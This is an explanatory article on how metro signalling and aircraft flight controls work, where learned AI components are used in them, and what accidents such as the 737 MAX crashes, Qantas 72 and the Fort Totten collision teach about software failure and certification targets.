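# AI and software malfunction in metro and aircraft control systems

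## How metro and aircraft control systems work and where AI is used in them

Metro and aircraft control systems are the sensors, computers and actuators that keep trains from colliding and keep aircraft within the speeds and attitudes at which they can fly safely. A malfunction is either the loss of a function or an unintended output, such as permission for a train to enter occupied track. A single malfunction can kill hundreds of people, so whoever builds or approves the system needs evidence in advance that malfunctions this serious will be extremely rare.

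Metro and aircraft control systems use two kinds of software. Engineers write conventional software as explicit instructions to meet stated requirements. Learned components, usually neural networks, get their behaviour from training on data, and are mostly what people mean by AI in trains and aircraft. Conventional software does nearly all of the controlling, and most of the recorded harm comes from it and from signalling.

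### A metro train under radio signalling

For about a century railways have detected trains with track circuits, which pass a current through the rails and register a train when its wheels short the circuit. Signals then keep each train out of a fixed block of track until the train ahead has left it. With communications-based train control (CBTC), each train works out its own position, reports it by radio and receives a limit on how far it may move, so the system doesn't depend on fixed blocks. In 2013 the US Federal Transit Administration reviewed one such system, on New York's Canarsie line (the L train), in enough detail to follow a train through a full cycle.

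The train first has to determine where it is. Unpowered transponders lie between the rails. A passing train energises each one, reads its identity and looks up its location in a track map stored on board. Between transponders, the train measures the distance it has travelled. Most systems do this by counting axle rotations and correcting for worn or slipping wheels. The Canarsie trains instead shine a laser on the top of the rail, photograph the speckled reflection, and calculate speed and distance from the shift between images.

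Trackside radios poll every train at least every half second, in which time a train at 60 km/h moves about eight metres. Each train's position goes to a zone controller, a computer responsible for one stretch of line. It also receives the positions of older trains without CBTC equipment, which track circuits still detect, and the state of the interlocking, the equipment that locks track switches in place and keeps two conflicting routes from being open at once. Among other things, the interlocking is meant to prevent a switch from moving under a train, as one did in New York in 1994, derailing the train and injuring 11 people.

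The zone controller uses all this information to calculate a movement authority, which it sends to the train. *Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System* (2011) describes this authority as ending a safe distance behind the rear of the train ahead.

The computer on the train turns the authority into a braking curve. Let v be the speed, b the braking rate the train can guarantee, and t the delay before the brakes take hold. The train then needs a stopping distance of

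vt + v²/2b.

With illustrative values of 1 m/s² for b and 2 seconds for t, a train at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 40 + 200 = 240 metres to stop. With 100 metres of authority left, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is about 12 m/s (44 km/h). Real curves also allow for gradients and for error in the measured position. Automatic train protection (ATP) compares the train's actual speed with the curve and applies the emergency brake if the speed exceeds it. As the train ahead moves off, new messages extend the authority. If messages stop, the authority stays where it was and the train has to brake.

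Automatic train operation (ATO) is a separate function that applies power and brakes to drive the train between stations. It operates below the speed curve that ATP enforces, so an ATO fault that makes the train run too fast should end in an emergency stop. The control centre has a supervision system that displays trains, requests routes and regulates the timetable. A CBTC guide from the National Academies Press classes supervision as "non-vital", the railway term for functions that the basic protection does not depend on. The current CBTC standard (IEEE, 2025) similarly requires a CBTC system to be able to carry out ATP but makes ATO and supervision optional.

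A railway can therefore install the protection and still choose how much of the driving to automate. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems (2026)* describes the usual scale, called the grades of automation (GoA).

| Grade | Who or what drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | A driver, on sight | San Francisco light rail on the street |
| GoA 1 | A driver, with ATP supervising | A CBTC train in manual mode |
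| GoA 2 | ATO, with a driver supervising | Canarsie line; San Francisco light rail in the subway |
| GoA 3 | The system, with staff on board but no driver | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| GoA 4 | The system, which also handles doors and emergencies | Paris's Meteor line |

San Francisco appears twice because its trains connect to the control system when they enter the subway and return to manual driving when they leave, according to SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project*. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from UITP, the international public transport association, counts 2,279 km of GoA 4 metro in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11% of the world's metro length. The United States is behind, with almost every system still requiring a driver or operator on board, according to *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026). Honolulu is an exception,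 and plans are under way in Washington and Los Angeles.

### From the pilot's hand to the control surface

In older airliners, cables and rods ran from the pilot's controls towards the elevators, ailerons and rudder. A fly-by-wire aircraft replaces most of those links with computers and electrical signals. When the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls back on the sidestick, sensors convert the movement into an electrical signal. The flight control computers use that signal and measurements of airspeed, attitude, acceleration and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) to calculate how far the elevators should move, and hydraulic actuators move them. Other sensors measure how the aircraft responds, and the process repeats many times a second.

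In normal operation, the A320's stick commands a load factor, meaning how hard the aircraft should pull up, rather than an elevator angle. The computers calculate the elevator movement needed to produce that load factor, and limit it if the full amount would overstress the airframe or stall the wing. This protection is the closest aircraft equivalent to ATP, but it depends heavily on the sensors. If they give a falsely high angle of attack, the computers will act to prevent a stall even though the wing is not about to stall.

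The autopilot is a layer above the flight control computers. The pilot selects an altitude or heading, and the autopilot calculates the pitch and bank needed to achieve it and sends those commands to the flight controls. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, but the pilot's inputs still go through the flight control computers.

Collision avoidance is handled by a separate system. The current one, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a wrong advisory could send the pilot towards the other aircraft. Pilots are instructed to comply and have only seconds to act, so they have little chance to check the advisory. Calling the system "only advisory" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The same applies to its successor, ACAS X, which uses very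 large decision tables that researchers have tried to compress into neural networks.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

The braking rule given earlier takes one line of conventional software, which applies the emergency brake if the remaining authority is less than vt + v²/2b. An engineer can trace that line to a requirement, check the formula and work out what it will do at every speed and distance.

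A train may also have to brake for a person on the track. Engineers can't write a rule that picks out a person from the pixels of an image in rain, at dusk or half hidden by a mast, so they collect images and draw a box round each person in them. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 2,500 such images containing 8,785 labelled people. Of these images, 1,500 are for training and the rest are split between validation and a final test, with each group drawn from different places. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights in a neural network until its boxes agree closely with the human ones. The trained network can then draw boxes on a new image and give each one a confidence score. Engineers use the test images to measure how often it is right. If it misses someone, they can't trace the mistake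 to a faulty line of code.

According to EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, conventional development breaks the requirements for a whole system down until each piece of software has its own, but learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully in this way. Learned behaviour also depends on the training data. H, McD and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*. They trained a detector on a public railway dataset and tested it on British main-line images taken 400 metres from green signals, a distance at which a driver at 125 mph should be able to read them. It made no valid detections. They attribute this to the training images, which had lower resolution and were intended for other tasks. The program ran without error, but its training data did not cover the situation it met. This was a quick check, so it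 is weak evidence of how well a purpose-built detector could perform.

### Random failure, systematic failure and the option of stopping

Hardware fails at random, for example when a connector corrodes or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Engineers cannot predict when a failure will happen, but they can estimate the rate, compare it with a numerical target and fit a spare unit. A systematic failure, by contrast, comes from a mistake in the requirements, design, code or data, and it recurs whenever the same conditions trigger it. A second identical computer gives no protection, because it contains the same mistake and meets the same conditions at the same time.

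The Canarsie line has a different defence against each type of error. Its "coded processors" attach check codes to data and instructions, so that a hardware fault or run-time error produces an invalid code and forces the system into a safe state. Siemens used the B method to prevent programming mistakes. In this method, engineers start from a mathematical specification and prove that each step towards the finished program is equivalent to the one before. Neither technique would detect a platform or switch in the wrong place on the track map, so the project compared two surveys prepared independently with different equipment.

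Errors in a learned component are systematic failures, because a fixed network will normally repeat a mistake when given exactly the same image. The errors can look random because nobody has a list of what triggers them, so it is easy to mistakenly treat a measured error rate as a hardware failure rate.

Trains and aircraft differ most in what can happen after a failure. Train control is fail-safe, which means that when a safety-critical part fails, the system usually stops the affected trains on protected track. Stopping is much safer than continuing without knowing whether the track ahead is clear, but it still carries risks. The Federal Transit Administration notes that passengers who climb out of a stranded train can fall, touch the live rail or walk into the path of another train, and that staff may have to move trains relying only on operating procedures for protection.

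An aircraft in flight can't stop to reach a safe state, as a train can. Its flight controls must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure. The A320 therefore carries several flight control computers of two types, with different processors and separately written software, and it switches to simpler control rules as computers or sensors fail. If the output of a train's learned obstacle detector is in doubt, the train can brake, though this causes some needless stops, whereas a doubtful learned component in an aircraft's flight controls can safely be switched off only if another system is ready to take over.

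### Where learned components are in use

A driverless metro does not have to run on machine learning. The age of metro automation, which UITP dates from 1981, suggests as much, and New York's Canarsie system is better evidence. Its suppliers adapted it from the system on Paris's driverless Meteor line, in service since 1998, so that it would work with a driver. The software that protects the trains consists of written rules and proofs. It does not need machine vision because, as Bätz and colleagues explain, restricted access and platform doors allow a metro to assume that the track ahead is clear. Learned components would also be difficult to get approved, since H and colleagues report that European railway standards give no concrete route for using them in train control. A driverless metro may still use machine learning elsewhere, for instance to plan maintenance.

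The table sorts current uses by whether the component could move or stop the vehicle, or only advises people and inspects equipment.

| | Could command movement | Advises or inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Metros | None in the ATP and ATO described above | Maintenance, scheduling and diagnostics, the main focus of rail AI research |
| Main-line trains | On trial: obstacle detection linked to the train's controls, not clearly a learned component | In development: AI obstacle detection to support remote drivers in depots |
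| Aircraft | Proposed: visual landing guidance | Under exploration: assistance to aircrew, predictive maintenance |
| Air traffic control | None named by EASA | Under exploration: assistance to controllers |

Main-line railways need learned perception more than metros do, because they have level crossings and open platforms. The most advanced trial is AutomatedTrain, by Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and partners. In *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, Claij (2026) describes a Siemens Mireo that prepared itself for service, left its depot and drove to its departure station with no driver at the controls, automatically detecting and reacting to obstacles. That is GoA 4, but the Mireo was at Siemens's own test centre, while a second train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, collected sensor data in its normal surroundings (Digitale Schiene Deutschland, *AutomatedTrain InnoTrans Handbook*,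 2026).

It is also less clear than the headlines suggest that AI drives the train in AutomatedTrain. Claij does not say whether the obstacle detection uses machine learning, and Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain environment sensor system* describes the project's data as a basis for "future AI functionalities". The follow-up project, RemODtrAIn, uses AI in a more modest role. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Konsortium entwickelt sichere Fernsteuerung mit KI-basierter Hinderniserkennung für den Betrieb im Bahndepot* (2025) describes the AI as a support system for remotely controlled trains in depots.

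Aviation is at an earlier stage in using AI for control. EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI that the industry is already exploring for aircrew, controllers, drones and maintenance. It describes near-term uses as likely to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and names no airliner in service with a learned component in its flight controls. The paper's scale for AI has four levels. Level 0 is background analysis with no link to decisions, level 1 assists a person, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 acts with little or no human intervention. Christensen and colleagues list research on recognising runways in camera images, guiding a landing by vision and spotting debris on the runway. The same runway-detection network could be at level 1 or level 3, depending on whether its output goes to a display or to the autopilot.

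## Learning from accidents caused by control systems

None of the systems at fault in the five cases below was a learned component. The cases differ in whether the fault lay in software, hardware or both.

| Event | Casualties | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 killed | False sensor readings, and software that relied on one sensor |
| Qantas flight 72, 2008 | 119 injured | A data unit that failed for unknown reasons, and a flaw in the software that filtered its data |
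| Washington Metro near Fort Totten, 2009 | 9 killed, 52 taken to hospital | Hardware |
| Joo Koon, Singapore, 2017 | 37 injured | Software logic, and a trackside circuit incompatible with it |
| Tsuen Wan line, Hong Kong, 2019 | 2 drivers taken to hospital | Software |

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during design that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, which means balancing it so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

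*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes the original design of MCAS. The system activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully up and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer movement with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS did not compare their readings.

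On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20° higher than the right one. As the nose lifted, a false stall warning began to shake the captain's control column, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by the Indonesian investigator KNKT, records the rest almost second by second. When the flaps came up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps for a while, and after they retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain trimmed back each time, usually for several seconds. Meanwhile, the first officer tried to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed and then read it out.

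About a minute before the recording ended, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer also trimmed back, but for one to four seconds at a time, while MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to eight. The trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 (lower means more nose-down), and the pull on the first officer's column reached 93 pounds (42 kg). All 189 people on board died.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same false reading and landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain then disconnected the electric trim with two cut-out switches, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements, but not the stall warning or the runaway trim. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. The troubleshooting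 procedure for the reported symptoms did not test the sensor's value, so, as KNKT points out, it could not have solved the problem.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5° just after take-off, 59° above the right sensor's reading. This crew did use the cut-out switches, after MCAS had acted twice, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. Preliminary data used by the NTSB show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that electric trim was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS acted once more and the nose dropped. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), killing 157 people.

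Boeing classed MCAS activating when it shouldn't as a "major" failure condition, two steps below "catastrophic", and the US regulator accepted this. Boeing based the classification on the assumption, in line with the regulator's guidance, that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning or the column getting heavier, trim back immediately, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off. The test pilots therefore faced a trim problem without the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that came with it on the accident flights.

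Most of the evidence suggests that the pilots' procedure was unreliable, although the earlier Lion Air crew saved their aircraft with it. According to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and the crew that survived had an extra pilot watching. The Ethiopian crew used the switches and still crashed. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed and resumed after a pause.

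MCAS lacked a check comparing two sensors that were already on board. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors it takes from the Indonesian report. Air101 (2019) reported that Boeing's revised software prevents MCAS from operating if the sensors differ by 5.5° or more, and normally lets it act only once. The sensors differed by about 20° and 59° on the two accident flights, so the 5.5° limit would have blocked MCAS on both.

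### Qantas flight 72, 2008

Comparing sensors helps only if the software that compares them is correct. The Airbus A330 has three units that measure airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) describes how the flight control computers combined these measurements. Normally the computers used the average angle of attack from units 1 and 2. If the value from either unit moved too far from the other two units' values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next values as valid.

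This filter removed almost all false spikes, but it failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike started the memory period, and the second arrived just as that period ended.

On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean, unit 1 began to produce spikes in all its measurements. Two minutes later, it produced two angle-of-attack spikes at an interval that the flight control computers could not filter out. The second spike was 50.6°, and the resulting average of 26° made the computers command 10° of nose-down elevator. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth. Of the 315 people on board, at least 119 were injured, 12 of them seriously. Among those whose seat-belt use the ATSB could establish, 31%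 of people wearing belts were injured, compared with 93% of people seated without them.

A larger error would probably have done less harm. Above 30°, the flight controls would have reverted to simpler rules, switching off one of the two mechanisms that pushed the nose down.

The ATSB never found out what started the spikes. The unit's processor was labelling some measurements as others, so that an altitude, for example, could be sent out as an angle of attack. Investigators thought a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference were each unlikely, and they lacked the evidence to confirm or rule out a stray particle hitting a chip. The trigger may therefore have been physical, although the flaw in the filter was a software design error.

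Airbus introduced that error in 1991 or 1992, while redesigning the filter to fix a problem found in flight tests. Its safety analysts considered that a false high reading could pitch the aircraft down, but they relied heavily on known equipment failures, which did not include repeated spikes. The ATSB thought that systematically checking every type of input in each mode, and especially when the mode changed, would probably have exposed the flaw. It doubted that the automated analysis tools available by 2011 would have done so.

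Service experience hadn't exposed the flaw either. In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft had produced spikes for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path. The accident was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours, a rate below 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which the certification guidance accepts for an effect this severe. A systematic flaw can meet such a numerical target simply because its trigger is rare.

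### Washington Metro near Fort Totten, 2009

A false report that a track is empty is the railway equivalent of a false angle-of-attack reading on an aircraft. In the Washington Metro's track circuits, a coded signal runs through the rails to a receiver. While the signal gets through, a relay stays closed and the section of track is marked vacant. A broken wire opens the relay just as a train does, so the usual failure is safe because it marks the section as occupied.

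The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes a failure in the opposite direction. Amplifiers in the circuit near Fort Totten were producing an unwanted oscillation that leaked through the equipment racks from the transmitter to the receiver, where it resembled the real signal. On 17 June 2009 technicians finished replacing the part that connects the circuit to the rails. The new part came from a different manufacturer, and they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to get the relay to close reliably. At that power the stray signal was strong enough to keep the relay closed even with a train on the section. For the next five days almost every train on the section went undetected.

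At first, the trains did not collide because they kept moving. An undetected train receives no speed command, which the equipment treats as a command of 0 mph, so it starts to brake. Most trains had enough momentum to reach the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, train 214 entered the section at about 25 mph, below the 45 mph it was allowed, because its operator was driving by hand in heavy traffic. It stopped with its whole length inside the section. The control system had already halted the train behind, train 112, but after 39 seconds it commanded that train to proceed at 55 mph. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train until train 112 was too close to stop. The operator of train 112 applied the emergency brake, but she and eight of her passengers died in the collision.

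In 2005, a metro track circuit near Rosslyn station had already failed to detect stopped trains, leading to two near-collisions. Engineers then wrote a better test, which would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the test. The control centre's computers did raise alarms, but they raised about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network, and these cleared themselves. The ATP equipment calculated speed commands only from the current state of each section and kept no record of where trains had been. It could therefore stop detecting a train in the middle of the line without changing the commands it sent to the train behind.

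This was a hardware fault that gave the software a false input. Amplifiers of this design are known to be prone to oscillation, and later tests found oscillation in the transmitters of 208 of Washington's track circuits. The weakness was systematic, unlike the random hardware failures that engineers deal with by fitting a spare, and it became dangerous when someone changed the power setting.

### Joo Koon, Singapore, 2017

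In Singapore, the signalling failed to detect half of a train while the city was replacing the East-West Line's system in stages. The new Tuas West Extension used communications-based train control (CBTC) supplied by Thales, and the rest of the line still used the old system, so trains switched between the two during a journey.

On 15 November 2017 a train left its depot with a fault in its on-board CBTC equipment. The enthusiast site Land Transport Guru infers that the computers at the two ends of the train had lost contact, so the new system registered three cars instead of six. Another software layer should still have kept a protective "bubble" around the train to hold other trains back. But Giam writes in *LTA’s explanation raises more questions than answers*, a commentary on the findings of Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA), that a trackside device at Clementi disabled the bubble.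 Torque reports that a circuit at a track point was incompatible with CBTC and removed the bubble.

A train stopped at Joo Koon station, and a second train came up behind it. The second train should have halted 10.7 metres away, according to the New Straits Times article *Technical glitch caused collision of SMRT trains* (2017). But the signalling system registered the train ahead as a three-car train, and the second train ran into it. The collision injured 37 people, all of whom left hospital within a week.

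According to Singapore's Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018), the new system's software logic did not account for a particular combination of failures, which arose from running two signalling systems on one line. Tests showed that the failures had to occur in a specific sequence, according to the ministry's *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*. The LTA found that the operator's actions did not cause the accident. The three-car explanation comes from the preliminary findings, and the details of how each protection was lost come partly from secondary accounts, so this sequence of events is less certain than the others.

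Thales corrected the logic and modified the circuit. Singapore also stopped running trains between the two systems until the whole line had changed over, which removed the conditions for the failure even if the new software was faulty.

### Tsuen Wan line, Hong Kong, 2019

Sixteen months later, two trains collided in Hong Kong during a test of another CBTC system, from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales. Thales had supplied versions of its system to 86 metros, but the part that failed in Hong Kong was new. The LTA pointed out that no two versions are identical, because each railway needs its own architecture and logic.

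Zone controllers usually come in pairs. The primary runs the line, and a "hot" standby holds the same data, ready to take over at once. Hong Kong's operator, MTR, had asked for a third controller, a "warm" standby, to keep trains running if both of the others failed. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), from the city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, explains that the designers deliberately did not copy some data to the warm standby, because bad data that brought down the main pair could bring it down too. This data included the conflict zones, places such as crossovers that only one train may enter at a time. When the warm standby took over, it had to rebuild this information from live trackside data and fixed data in its own database.

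Because of a programming error made in July 2017, the combining step never ran. When the warm standby took over, its data did not include the crossover at Central station as a conflict zone.

At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, outside service hours, MTR was using 34 trains to rehearse a rush-hour failure of both main controllers. The warm standby controller let two trains onto the crossover at the same time. One train hit the other even though its driver had pressed the emergency stop button. It was travelling at 19 km/h and the other at 31 km/h. Hospital staff examined both drivers and discharged them the same day.

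Twenty months of checks had missed the error, partly because there was no written requirement to check against. The design documents listed some types of data that the warm standby would not receive, but did not mention conflict zones. No one had fully simulated conflicting routes with both main controllers out of action, either in the factory or on site. After the accident, investigators ran this scenario on simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto and reproduced the collision.

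Here too, an independent safety assessor warned MTR in October 2018 that defects in the safety process could lead to an unsafe event. In February and March 2019 the assessor added that it did not believe the system fully met the recognised standards. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's job was to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not for tests with many trains, and one of EMSD's outside experts found that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop. MTR blamed the contractor, while the government criticised MTR for relying too much on the contractor, according to Tsang, in *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash*.

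### Recurring mechanisms

Several mechanisms recur across these five accidents, although the equipment involved was quite different. The accidents were chosen because investigators explained them well, so they can't show how common each type of fault is.

Some of these accidents happened because software correctly followed a wrong or incomplete requirement. MCAS followed its design when it trimmed the aircraft in response to a false reading, and so did the Qantas filter when it accepted the second spike. Testing a program against its requirements won't find this kind of mistake. The Hong Kong failure was a coding error, but the gap in the design documents made it much harder to catch.

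All five also involve false or missing state, which is the information a controller holds about the vehicle and its surroundings. Most of the commands would have been reasonable if that information had been true. Lowering an aircraft's nose is sensible when it is about to stall, as is sending a train forward when the track is empty. This suggests that designers should ask, for each stored or measured value, what the system will do if the value is wrong and whether anything else on board could contradict it. The 737 MAX had a second sensor, and Washington's equipment could have recorded that a train had entered a section and not left it.

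Changeovers are a third weak point. At Joo Koon, trains were passing between old and new signalling, and at Tsuen Wan a standby controller was taking over. The Qantas flaw involved a much smaller changeover, from a remembered value back to a live one. At Fort Totten, a new part from one manufacturer had to work with older modules from another. In each case the normal state before the change had worked well for a long time, or at least had been tested much more than the change itself.

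The hardest faults to design against are those that defeat the main system and its backup together. The A330's primary flight computers all used the same filtering algorithm, so they shared its flaw. On the 737 MAX, the crew was the backup, but the false reading that set off MCAS also set off the stall warning and the instrument disagreements, which made it harder for the crew to see what was wrong. The designers of Hong Kong's metro control system made the warm standby different to avoid shared faults, but the extra code this required contained the error. An independent backup is worth having, but it needs at least as much testing as the part it replaces.

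The faults behind the Lion Air, Qantas and Fort Totten accidents had all appeared earlier without killing anyone. A harmless event may be the only warning operators get of a rare systematic failure, and investigating it as if it had ended badly costs little compared with an accident.

### What carries over to learned components

These accidents cannot show how often learned components fail, or whether one has already caused an accident on a railway or in an airliner. Very few learned components can command movement, so they have had little opportunity to cause accidents, and even a record with no accidents would be weak evidence that they are safe.

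Most of the mechanisms above would still apply to a neural network. Requirements are likely to be a bigger problem, because the training data partly replaces them. If the images contain no one lying on the track, the network may never learn to detect such a person, and a test set with the same gap will not reveal the failure. False inputs remain a problem. A network will produce an output from a dirty or misaligned camera, just as MCAS did from a bad sensor, so it also needs an independent check.

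State and changeovers matter once the network is part of a larger system. A detector that examines each camera frame separately may miss a person in one of them. If the braking software uses only the latest frame, the person then disappears from its data, much as train 214 did at Fort Totten. The obvious remedy is to keep the detection for a short time, but engineers must then decide what the software does when that time runs out, and a badly chosen rule could repeat the Qantas flaw. The code that stores the detection and applies the rule would be conventional software, which engineers can check in the usual ways.

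Separately written programs can share mistakes, and so can neural networks with different designs. Two networks may both miss the same person if their developers trained them on the same images. The common cause in networks may be something missing from the data, which is harder to spot than a copied algorithm.

Learned components mainly change how failures begin and how engineers can repair them. The software failures described here needed unusual triggers, such as two spikes 1.2 seconds apart or the loss of two controllers, but a learned component can fail on an ordinary scene. In the British test mentioned earlier, a detector found no signals at 400 metres without any equipment fault. The systematic check that the ATSB recommended is also far harder to carry out on a learned component. The A330's filter took in three angle-of-attack values and had two modes, whereas a single camera image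 can contain millions of pixel values, and nobody can list all the combinations that matter.

Neural networks also have to be repaired differently. Once investigators understood the Qantas and Hong Kong failures, they could identify the faulty rule or step, and engineers could change it and test the change. When a network fails to detect a person, there may be no single weight to correct. Engineers can retrain it with more images of that kind, but retraining may also change how it behaves on other images, including ones it previously handled correctly. They therefore have to retest the whole component, not only the case that failed.

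## Identifying hazards and setting failure-rate targets

Before a system can carry passengers, its designers have to identify possible accidents, work back to their causes, and decide how unlikely each accident must be. Aviation and rail both set a maximum failure rate for a safety function and a level of rigour for its development. Engineers devised these methods for conventional systems, and regulators are still working out how to extend them to components that use machine learning.

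### Severity classes and hourly targets in aviation

An aircraft manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as controlling pitch or showing the pilots their airspeed, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They do this before they decide how the equipment will work, because the answers shape the design. One function usually has several failure conditions. Pilots can see when an airspeed display goes blank and turn to the standby instrument, but they may act on a wrong speed that looks believable, so the wrong reading can be classed as more severe.

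The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions into five classes and limits the average probability per flight hour of each. Two industry standards, ARP4754B for developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A for assessing their safety, link the same classes to development assurance levels (DALs).

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
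|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) | D |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |

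The standards allow a manufacturer to relax some of this rigour if it uses independent items. For example, two independent items at level B can replace one at level A. Companies are still getting used to the newest edition, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives non-binding advice on the parts that may be hard to apply.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both the share of accidents caused by systems and the number of failure conditions were rough guesses. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed to it have had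 an acceptable record, but it warns against treating it as a target accident rate. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year would have any given catastrophic failure about once in 330 years. If all hundred occurred at that rate, the fleet would have one of them about every three years.

A low calculated failure rate isn't enough for approval either. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. And if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure condition can occur, a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ doesn't make that condition acceptable.

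### Hazard rates and integrity levels on the railway

Railway engineers usually start from a hazard, such as a train receiving permission to enter occupied track, and set a tolerable hazard rate for it. Suppose the limit is one collision from this cause per billion operating hours. If one wrong permission in five would lead to a collision, the tolerable hazard rate is five per billion hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If only one in fifty would lead to a collision, because drivers usually see the train ahead, the tolerable hazard rate is ten times higher.

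The engineers divide that rate among the functions that could cause the hazard and use each function's share to determine its safety integrity level (SIL). In the European signalling standard EN 50129, SIL 4 covers rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each lower level allows rates ten times higher, so SIL 1 covers 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵. A function allocated the entire hazard rate in the example would need SIL 4 under the stricter assumption and SIL 3 under the looser one. The SIL is therefore derived from the target rate, whereas in aviation both the target rate and the DAL are derived from severity.

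The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) gives three ways to justify a change to a European railway that is significant for safety, and calculating a failure rate is only one of them. The company making the change decides whether it is significant by considering factors such as how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it can be reversed. An independent body then assesses the work.

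- **Codes of practice.** If the company follows written rules that the railway industry widely recognises and that suit the hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis.
- **Comparison with a reference system.** The company can point to a similar system that has proved safe in use. It must have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operating and environmental conditions.
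- **Explicit estimation.** Otherwise the company estimates the risk itself. For electronic systems, a failure that could lead directly to an accident with many victims needs no further reduction at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour or below. For one that could kill a very small number of people, the figure is 10⁻⁷.

Comparison covers only what the systems have in common, although it appeals to suppliers with many customers. The service record of 86 other metros was not evidence that the third controller in Hong Kong was safe, because that part was new. Learned components have the same difficulty, with hardly any service record in train control. They also have no established railway code of practice, so the main route left is explicit estimation, which, unlike the other routes, requires a number.

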